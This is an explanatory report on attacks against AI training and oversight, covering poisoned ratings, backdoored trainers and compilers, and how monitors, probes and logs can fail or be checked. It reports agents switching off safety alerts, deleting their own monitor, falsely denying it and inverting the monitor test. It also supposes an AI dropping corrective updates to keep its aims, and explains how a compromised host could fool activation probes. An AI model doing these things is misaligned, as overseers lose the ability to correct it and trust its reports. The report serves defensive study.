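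The two research groups disagree about whether a large dataset protects the developer. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 genuine ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, while Rando and Tramèr conclude the reverse from their own runs. If Hillel and colleagues are right, a company with millions of users is no safer than a small one, and may be easier to attack because it accepts ratings from more strangers. The question is open because the dataset sizes each group tested cover at most a small fraction of the range between these experiments and a commercial product.

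### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, intruders breached Mercor, a company that recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services, and the code collected passwords and keys from machines that installed the library. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

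Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The extent of the theft is disputed. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Nolan reports that the gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), with claims that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the suits.

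AI developers worried more about their training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) relays Wired's reporting that the intruders may have obtained them. In June, after outside investigators had finished, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers run the work on their own platforms. It also said that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it. However, Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had ended its work with Mercor after a security review. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

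Mercor did not say in either statement whether the intruder changed any training data. An extortion gang has much more reason to steal data than to alter it, since it makes money by advertising what it has taken and would gain nothing from quietly changing ratings. But a stolen password that lets an intruder read a database often lets them change it too, and a few days would be more than enough to alter the 212 comparisons that broke Rando and Tramèr's reward model. The customers' use of their own platforms may also have limited this danger, because an intruder at the vendor would then have had to log in as individual raters to change anything.

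### Intrusion by a model, and persuasion

The evidence on human attackers is uneven. The Mercor intruders are real, but they are known only to have stolen data. The dishonest raters come from experiments whose designers gave them access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoning the ratings used to train image generators, acknowledges that access to the workforce is "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

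A model that broke into the pipeline and rewrote ratings would come closest to Shulman's scenario. OpenAI's account of the July 2026 intrusion describes no change to human ratings, though it leaves open whether the agents reached the systems that hold rewards. Ratings are a less immediate target than the reward store because, once the developer has trained the reward model, changes to the ratings have no effect until someone trains on them again. A model that changed them would therefore mostly alter its successors. The change could last longer, however, because developers reuse preference data for several models. An agent with internet access might not need to break in, since it could open accounts on a product and vote on responses.

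A model can also get good ratings for bad answers by persuading the rater, without anyone tampering with a database. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and partly blamed its own focus on short-term feedback.

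Computer security cannot prevent rater errors, because the stored rating is exactly the one the rater gave. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. By hiring more raters, the developer would only measure that error more precisely. The remedies are to give raters more time, better tools or more expertise, and to test them on answers whose faults the developer already knows.

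### Checking the ratings

The simplest check is to have two people judge the same pair. In the earlier example, two honest raters would disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A rater who secretly reverses one label in ten would disagree with honest colleagues 24.4% of the time. Over 200 duplicated comparisons, about 13 in every 1,000 honest raters would disagree at least that often by chance, so the check can identify suspects but can't prove they are dishonest. Someone who then read the dishonest rater's roughly 49 disagreements would find the same odd word in about 16 of them. Second opinions from copies of the same AI model are much less useful because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

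Duplicate ratings cost money, and the dataset Rando and Tramèr used had none. The same person wrote each prompt and chose between its answers, so their attacker could supply both the trigger and the false label. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people. A rater who wanted to plant a trigger would then need an accomplice, or would have to be lucky in who received the prompt.

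Control questions, which have a known correct choice and look like ordinary work, catch raters who click at random or cannot do the job. They are weak against a rater who answers dishonestly only when a secret trigger word appears. The developer writes the questions without knowing this word, so the rater can answer them all correctly.

Automatic filters have a mixed record. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that searching for poisoned pairs did not work, because the attacker's answers closely resembled genuine ones. They had more success training the reward model and the language model on separate data. *SAFER* identifies safety-related features in the reward model and uses them to choose which pairs to remove. An attacker can use the same features to choose a few pairs to corrupt, so the developer has to guard the tool as well as the data.

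The platform can protect ratings from later tampering by signing each record when the rater submits it. The signature should cover the prompt, both answers, the order in which they appeared, the choice, the date and an identifier for the rater. Editing any of these invalidates the signature, and someone with access only to the database cannot re-sign the altered record if the signing key is kept on a different system. Signatures cannot reveal a dishonest rater or an account used by someone else.

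Restricting a vendor's access limits how far an intruder there can get. The vendor's staff and software need permission to submit ratings, but not to read the rest of the database, learn which questions are controls or log in to the machines that train the model. The developer can also send some of one vendor's comparisons to another for a second opinion. If a vendor announces a breach like Mercor's, a developer with signed and dated records can set aside everything that arrived between 24 and 30 March, train a second reward model without it and look for prompts on which the two models rank responses differently.

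## The software that updates the weights

Rewards and human ratings affect a model only when the trainer turns them into weight updates. Someone with write access to the trainer could therefore decide what the model learns without altering any grader or rating. An intruder might gain that access through one of the cluster software flaws described earlier, or with an administrator's stolen password.

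In the trainer, a data loader picks the examples for each step, and a program called the optimiser uses the gradients to change the weights. An intruder could alter the data loader, the optimiser or any other part of the process.

| Part of the trainer | Its job | What an intruder could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | Chooses the examples in each batch and their order | Favour some lessons or leave them out |
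| Loss function | Measures the model's errors | Teach a second, hidden task |
| Gradients | Give the direction of change for each weight | Cancel, reverse or enlarge a correction |
| Optimiser state | Stores running averages of past gradients | Keep pushing the weights long after the edit |
| Compiler | Translates code into instructions for the chips | Run something other than the source code |
| Checkpoints | Let training resume, and become the finished model | Undo training or substitute another model |

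The optimiser state is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the finished model. In one common method, the optimiser stores a velocity for each weight:

velocity = 0.9 × old velocity − learning rate × gradient

new weight = old weight + velocity

If an intruder adds 0.01 to a stored velocity once, the unaltered code moves the corresponding weight by an extra 0.009 at the next step, 0.0081 at the step after, and so on. The extra movement totals 0.09 unless later gradients counteract it.

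### Changes that need no understanding of the network

Suppose a developer discovers at step 90,000 that a model deceives its testers, and spends the next 10,000 steps training it to stop. An intruder could cancel those updates, or wait until the end and replace the final checkpoint with the one from step 90,000. The older checkpoint has the same size and format, and does about as well on tests of general ability because the model had learned nearly everything by then. A test for deception would reveal the swap, unless the intruder also controlled the test or the model recognised that it was being tested.

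An intruder who cancels only a few updates is harder to notice than one who cancels them all, which stops the loss from falling. If a model deletes tests in 1% of its rollouts and the trainer silently drops those rollouts, the model still learns from the other 99%, and the training curves look almost normal. Training no longer penalises the deletions directly, though it may still make them slightly rarer by making other behaviour more likely.

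### Loss code, data order and compilers

An intruder who wants to add a new behaviour to a model has to change what the updates train it to do. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) did this by altering only the code that computes the loss. Their attacker couldn't see the training data, watch the code run or inspect the resulting model. The altered code trained the model on a second task and automatically balanced it against the main one. They made image classifiers respond to a single changed pixel, a face-counting model secretly recognise particular people, and a review classifier rate every review containing a certain name as positive. These models were far smaller than current language models.

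A careful reader of the source code could find such a change, but automated tests probably would not have found it. The tests in three popular code collections checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. The extra task also slows training, although the attacker can limit the delay by adding the task only when the model has almost finished learning.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only how the data loader arranged the training examples, not the examples themselves or the code. Order matters because each update moves the weights before the trainer computes the next gradient. A weight might start at 0, with one example pulling it towards 1 and another pulling it equally hard towards −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first example moves the weight to 0.1. The second then pulls slightly harder, with a gradient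 of 1.1, and the weight ends at −0.01. In the opposite order, it ends at +0.01. The difference is small, but an attacker can repeat the reordering over many steps.

Rearranging the examples among batches cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, from 90.5% to 26.1%. It cut a small text classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 56.5%. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered the image classifiers' accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points and had almost no effect on the text classifier.

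A developer would notice a collapse like this, but might miss a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues picked genuine examples whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones. Another image classifier then gave the attacker's chosen answer to 91% of images with the trigger, or 68% if the attacker had no access to the model. Ordinary poisoning achieved 99%. Results varied widely between runs. The attacker used the first pass through the data to collect the examples, whereas developers of large language models typically train on most of their pretraining text only once. An intruder who could already read the whole dataset would not need that first pass.

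Even a correctly trained network can behave differently after a compiler translates it for the chips that will run it. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a compiler to insert a backdoor into the models it translated. The trigger always activated the backdoor, and inputs without a trigger gave the same outputs as before. One text trigger did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The tests used image models and BERT, an early language model.

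This attack leaves the weights, data and training records clean, so inspecting a checkpoint does not reveal it and retraining does not remove it. The attacker needs full control of the relevant part of the compiler. Clifford and colleagues note that intruders have already added a malicious component to PyTorch, so the supply chain for such software is a realistic target. They did not test an attack on the compiler used during training, but say one could be carried out.

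### Backdoors that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every practical test. Their first theorem applies to any classifier. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, so that only someone with a secret key can produce inputs that trigger the backdoor. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Someone who examined the inside of the model might still find the check.

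The second theorem gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of models. If the attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of network, one of which has a single hidden layer, but not for the much deeper networks behind language models. Both theorems also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, as much of modern cryptography does.

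Kaneko (2026) later showed in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If training on those labels taught the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The result also covers poisoned preference ratings such as those in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

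Kaneko's proof does not cover attackers who choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. An intruder in the trainer can do both, so they may be able to hide a backdoor in a way that a dishonest rater cannot. The proof's result for defenders is also less reassuring than it sounds, because someone must first collect examples of the trigger, which may be the harder task.

### Flipped bits in memory

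An attacker may be able to change weights without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each weight as a string of bits, and Rowhammer attacks flip bits in one part of the memory by rapidly accessing a neighbouring part. Depending on which bit flips, a weight of 0.75 in the usual 32-bit format can become −0.75, about 2.6 × 10^38, or a number that differs from 0.75 by less than a ten-millionth.

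*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on NVIDIA GPUs and used them to reduce the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that flipping one bit can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. In a passage reproduced on the security site CISO2CISO, the paper reports that the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time on average and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.06%.

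Researchers have since found limits to these attacks and stronger versions. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier researchers assumed that a backdoor attacker could flip any chosen bit, but each memory chip has its own pattern of weak bits, and unwanted flips can wreck the model. Their reported success often came from a single favourable device.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte of memory on an RTX A6000 workstation card, compared with 16 in the first attack. NVIDIA's main recommended defence is error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. Lin and colleagues still crashed the card about once an hour with error correction on, and showed that an attacker could gain administrator rights. They tested four workstation cards. Developers mostly train large models on data-centre chips with a different kind of memory, so the results may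 not apply to them.

Language models are also sensitive to single bit flips, but the known effects are usually obvious. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that one flip can make a model repeat the same text whatever the input, while other flips have much less effect. *TFL* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single flip severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

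Most of this research concerns models in use. If a flip occurs during training, later updates build on the changed weight and later checkpoints contain it. The closest evidence comes from accidental hardware faults. These can also go unnoticed if staff watch only the loss, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found, in experiments with models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, that recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked suspicious prevented much of the damage. Such faults also make an attack harder to recognize, because staff may blame a strange update on a bad chip.

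### Recording a run and checking it at random

A developer can detect later changes to a checkpoint with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and finding a different file with the same hash is not feasible. Hashing takes little computing time compared with training. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to speed this up by hashing many pieces in parallel on the GPUs.

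Hashes stored where the intruder can't change them would reveal the replaced checkpoint in the earlier example. But if the training software computes an update wrongly, the hash of the result will still match the saved weights, so the only way to find the error is to compute the update again.

Repeating the entire run to check for tampering would take as much compute as the original training, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed repeating only a sample of it. Suppose an intruder tampers with 100 steps of a 100,000-step run, and an auditor repeats 1,000 steps chosen at random. Each sampled step has a 99.9% chance of being untampered, so the chance that the sample contains no tampered steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The audit therefore has about a 63% chance of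 detecting the tampering. If the intruder tampers with only one step, that chance falls to 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%.

| Steps the intruder alters | Chance of detection with 1,000 steps repeated | Chance of detection with 10,000 steps repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Auditing a sample of training steps works well against tampering that needs many steps, such as manipulating the order of data, but badly against a single edit. To catch one altered step with 95% probability, the auditor would have to repeat 95% of the training. Hashes partly make up for this by letting the auditor check, with little computation, that every step began with exactly the weights that the previous step produced. This catches any swap of checkpoints between steps unless the intruder disguises it as the result of a step.

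Storage makes the audit harder. To repeat a step, the auditor needs the weights and optimiser state from just before it. For a model with a trillion weights, these might take 12 terabytes, so saving them for each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 million terabytes. A developer might therefore save a checkpoint every 100 steps and let the auditor repeat ten of the 1,000 segments between them. This still covers 1,000 steps, but the chance of detecting tampering now depends on how the altered steps are spread across segments. The audit has about a 65% chance of catching an intruder who alters one step in each of 100 segments, but only a 1% chance if all 100 altered steps are in the same segment.

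*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by auditing during training. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer commits to the hashes of all its checkpoints. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the trainer can delete the other checkpoints. The draw uses a number that does not exist until after the commitment, so an intruder cannot know in advance which steps are safe to alter. *OVIG* (2026) also selects its sample after the commitment and has a committee repeat the selected steps.

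An earlier scheme shows why the choice should be random. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer logs the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used, to prove that it trained the model. Verifiers were to repeat only the steps that changed the weights most. This saved work but made the audit predictable, and other researchers soon produced false logs that passed it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes further weaknesses.

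Rerunning training steps also cannot reveal faults in code that the auditor copies from the cluster. If an intruder altered the loss function before training began, a correct rerun of the altered code gives the recorded result. The auditor therefore needs source code that people have reviewed and a compiler from outside the cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues add, based on their second theorem, that the trainer must not choose its own random numbers. In reinforcement learning, someone must also check the rollouts and rewards separately, because the trainer receives them as inputs.

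### Why honest runs give different results

An auditor who repeats a step correctly may still get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and the order can change with the type of chip, the number of machines or the size of the batch. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such small effects can end with meaningfully different models.

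One solution is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each kind of operation and reports that its method withstood the attacks it tested. In general, though, any tolerance leaves room for tampering. If accidental errors are each as large as the limit but random in direction, 100,000 of them add up to roughly 316 times the limit. An intruder who pushes every error in the same direction could move a weight by 100,000 times the limit without failing a check.

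The alternative is to make every machine add numbers in the same order, so that honest results match exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did something similar in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They recorded rounding decisions and got identical results on three types of GPU. Their largest model, GPT-2, had 117 million weights. Arun and colleagues later fixed the order of operations for a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, which made training about 60% slower. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a fully auditable run, took about five times as long as ordinary software on six machines with a slow network.

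Exactly repeatable training may slow larger developers down less. *DASH* (2026) reports that it can reduce speed by up to 37.9% and presents a way to recover part of the loss. The paper also describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the software that trained DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as repeatable from end to end.

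Reinforcement learning adds another source of error, because the inference servers and the trainer may calculate different probabilities for the same text, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes repeatable inference software that at first reduced throughput by about 61.5% and later by about 34%. Engineers have extended this software to fully repeatable reinforcement learning. Exact audits of large models therefore look possible, but they would take much more computing time.

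### Second runs and mathematical proofs

Arun and colleagues designed their system for customers who rent computers they do not trust. Two providers train the same model and submit hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a referee finds the first training step at which the two runs diverge, and then the first operation in that step whose results differ. The referee repeats only that operation to see which provider is wrong. This works if at least one provider is honest.

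A developer could use the same method on two of its own clusters, but this would cost at least twice as much as a single run. Clusters that share administrators, a compiler or a vulnerable library could also produce the same wrong answer. Their hashes would then match, and the referee would have no disagreement to resolve.

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets someone check, without repeating the run or seeing the weights or data, that a hidden model resulted from correct training on a fixed dataset. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version for logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extended the approach to image networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put the proving time for that extension at about 15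 minutes per step for a network called VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would need almost three years of proving. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation being proved.

Some researchers make proofs faster by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a preprint, claims 17 to 31 seconds per step when training changes only a small add-on to the model. This is much faster than the other estimates and needs independent confirmation. Liang and colleagues prove only that a fixed checkpoint achieves a certain score on examples the auditor picks afterwards. Their prototype took 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights. Such a proof would expose a developer who lied about a score, but a model with a backdoor could pass if none of the examples contained the trigger.

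| Method | Source | Largest model | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing checkpoints | Arun and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 15 seconds per checkpoint | The trainer may have computed the weights wrongly |
| Exactly repeatable training | *OPEN-1B* | About 1 billion weights | About 5 times ordinary training | The code itself may be malicious |
| Two runs and a referee | Arun and colleagues | About 1 billion weights | Two runs, each about 60% slower | Both runs may share a fault |
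| Proof of every step | *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step | The data or training method may be bad |
| Proof of a score | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations | The test may miss the backdoor |

Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the auditor must not see the model, for example when a government wants to check a company's claims. A developer checking its own cluster can show the checkpoints to a separate internal team, which can repeat randomly chosen training steps. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and is, for now, the only one of these checks on the training process that looks practical for a very large model.

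### Whether a model would know what to change

An AI that gained write access to the software that trains its successor might know how to damage that successor but not how to give it a particular aim. No one can read a large network well enough to say which weights to change for that purpose, and random changes would not help. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), random bit flips wrecked a small language model in 26 of 500 trials and left it close to normal in most of the others.

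This is a good reason to doubt that direct edits to the weights are dangerous, but it does not apply to edits that keep a model as it is. An AI that wanted to keep its present aims could restore an old checkpoint or drop the updates meant to change those aims, without knowing how the weights represent them.

Adding a new behaviour does not require such knowledge either, because the attacker can let training find the weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker only had to specify the behaviour in code and never saw the model. A capable language model acting as the attacker could write training examples of the new behaviour.

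But those experiments taught narrow responses to a trigger. Instilling an aim is harder because the aim has to guide the successor in situations that the examples do not cover. Developers cannot reliably achieve this even when they can test the model as often as they like. An AI that tried it in secret might produce a successor that shared neither its own aims nor its developers', so the AI would have reason to prefer the cruder edits.

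The AI would also have to guess which updates to drop, because a maths exercise might slightly change how a model behaves elsewhere. If it dropped too many, the model would stop improving and staff might investigate. It could find out more by training copies of itself with and without certain examples, but this would take many GPU hours. A record of the cluster's jobs, kept where the AI could not edit it, would show that someone had used those hours.

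## Monitors, interpretability tools and logs

A record of a cluster's jobs provides protection only if someone acts on it. A program must record the event, the record must reach a monitor, the monitor must raise an alert, a person must read the alert, and someone must stop the run. In 2026, OpenAI had trouble with every one of these steps.

| Link | How it can fail | Case at OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
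| A program records the event | Nothing records it, or the record is false from the start | In July, some agents falsified the recorded output of their own commands |
| The record reaches a monitor | The monitor does not cover that kind of work, or someone has switched it off | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the July tests |
| The monitor raises an alert | It misses the event, or its threshold is too high | OpenAI reports no alert for four boundaries that agents crossed between 8 and 13 July |
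| A person reads the alert | The message never arrives, or false alarms bury it | On 3 October, an agent switched off alerts meant for the security team |
| Someone stops the run | Staff misjudge the alert, or have no quick way to act on it | Staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June |

Every link has to work, so the chain can't be more reliable than its weakest link. Suppose the first four links each work 99% of the time, but staff stop the run only 60% of the time. A bad act would then lead staff to stop the run in 0.99^4 × 0.6, or about 58% of cases. A perfect monitor would raise that figure by less than one percentage point, while staff who stopped the run 99% of the time would raise it to 95%.

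### How much the monitors cover

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its internal coding agents. According to AI News, the monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its maximum reasoning effort, and it reads the full record of each session, including the messages, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

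The monitor examined each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to Entre Líneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol y GPT-6) desactivaron* (2026). In its first five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts that people had to review, and none reached the most serious level. Staff can handle that volume, which is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, but the count doesn't measure how many bad sessions the monitor missed. A monitor that reads sessions only after they end also can't prevent anything the agent does during them.

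Some sessions never reach a monitor. METR and Redwood Research estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring in July 2026, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* puts the share at 75% to 94% of all such traffic. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that this range applies only to traffic through the Responses API, a general interface for programs that call OpenAI's models, and that the share for Codex, the company's coding agent, was 99.2%. If 75% to 94% of traffic were monitored and bad acts were spread evenly, a monitor that caught 99% of the bad acts in the traffic it checked would catch 74% to 93% of all bad acts. Bad acts may not be spread evenly, since an agent that could choose its route would have a reason to choose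 an unmonitored one.

The same pilot review ran from 21 July to 11 August and found several weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI reported patching everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

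### Two agents that disabled their own oversight

Two incidents in October 2026 show how an ordinary coding job can disrupt monitoring. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employees' comments on Slack, and told it not to send messages there. While repairing a fault in the testing system, the agent took this instruction to cover automatic safety alerts as well, and switched them off. According to Entre Líneas, the monitor kept running and storing its reports, but the people responsible no longer received them in real time.

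Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Another system had warned the agent not to disable the monitor even temporarily. The agent also replaced the automatic test that checked for a monitor with one that checked that there was none. The original test should have caught the deletion, but the agent had permission to edit both the test and the monitor.

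OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" and had not decided whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Overzealousness could explain the first case, but it fits the second less well, given the warning and the false denial. In either case, the agents could disable the safeguards because they were part of the software the agents had been asked to change. This is one reason to have separate staff administer monitors through separate accounts.

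Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports that OpenAI has since changed Auto-Review to block attempts to disable monitoring. Auto-Review is a program that checks the actions of Codex agents, and OpenAI requires it for internal use. The change protects agents' sessions on Codex. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several agents launch software with monitoring already switched off. A developer therefore also needs an independent list of what is running to compare with the list of what is monitored.

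### Activation probes

A model's written reasoning can leave things out, so researchers also look for warning signs in its activations. At a chosen point inside the network, the model's state while it processes one word is a list of numbers, the activation vector *h*. An activation probe turns this list into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b)

As in the reward model, σ is the logistic function. The probe has its own list of numbers, *w*, the same length as *h*. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and *b* shifts every score up or down. To build a probe for deception, researchers run the model on examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, save the activations, and find the values of *w* and *b* that best predict the labels.

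Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let *h* be (2, −1, 0.5), *w* be (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and *b* be −1. Then w·h is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7, and the score is σ(0.7), about 0.67. This is above the alarm threshold of 0.5, so the probe raises an alert.

The calculation costs almost nothing compared with running the model. But the activations exist only in the memory of the machine that runs the model, so the probe has to run on that machine or trust it to pass them on. Anyone who controls the host therefore controls every part of the result:

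- **The activations.** The host can give the probe the activations from a harmless request.
- **The probe's numbers.** Lowering *b* from −1 to −3 reduces the score in the example to σ(−1.3), about 0.21.
- **The threshold.** Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 suppresses the alert and leaves the score unchanged.
- **The alert.** The host can calculate everything correctly and then discard the message.

Someone could make any of these changes without understanding how the model represents deception. To detect a change to *w*, *b* or the threshold, the developer can store a hash of the probe's settings elsewhere and compare it with a hash of the settings in use. To detect false activations, a second machine can load the same checkpoint, repeat a random sample of requests and compare its values of *h* with those the probe received, allowing for rounding. To check whether alerts still arrive, the developer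 can send requests that should trigger one. A regular signal that the monitor is running is weaker evidence, because it would continue if someone had changed only the threshold.

A probe can also become less accurate without an intruder, because each weight update can change the activations that the same text produces. A probe fitted to one checkpoint may work poorly on a later one. A developer who uses a probe throughout training has to refit it from time to time, and so needs to protect the labelled examples and the fitting program as well as the probe.

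### What developers have used them for

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights. The model had to deceive in realistic settings, for example by hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

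False alarms are one reason to be cautious about relying on probes. If a model writes 10 million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag about 95 deceptive responses and 100,000 honest ones. Only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. A probe is therefore more useful as a first filter that takes little compute and passes suspicious cases to a slower monitor.

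Google DeepMind has used probes in roughly this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes probes that look for users seeking help with cyberattacks. Earlier designs worked poorly on inputs much longer than those in their training data, so the researchers developed new ones. Combining a probe with a language model that acts as a second judge gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and the findings informed probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that it had also built probes into its filters for dangerous requests. These systems mainly watch for misuse by people. The evidence that a probe can catch a model deceiving its own developer comes mostly from experiments like Apollo's, in which researchers knew which responses were deceptive.

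Developers also use interpretability tools to audit a model before release. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internal features and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Later that year, the company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described internal patterns related to the model's awareness that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggested that the model's good behaviour was partly a response to being tested.

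An audit is easier to protect than a live probe. Auditors can copy a checkpoint to a separate machine and install their own tools there, so an intruder on the training cluster cannot change the readings. They then need to confirm that the copy is the model the developer will release, which they can do by comparing hashes. A live probe lacks this separation, but it can monitor the model during real work, including in situations the auditors did not anticipate.

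### Logs that reveal later changes

Staff often discover misconduct weeks afterwards, and by then an intruder may have edited the logs. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry gets a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

If an intruder changes entry 500 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, that entry's hash no longer matches, and correcting it causes a mismatch at entry 501. To hide the change, the intruder would have to recompute every hash from entry 500 to the end of the log. A program can do this in moments, so the chain is useful only if someone has kept a recent hash where the intruder cannot reach it. If the machine sends its latest hash to a separate system every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last minute of entries without causing a mismatch.

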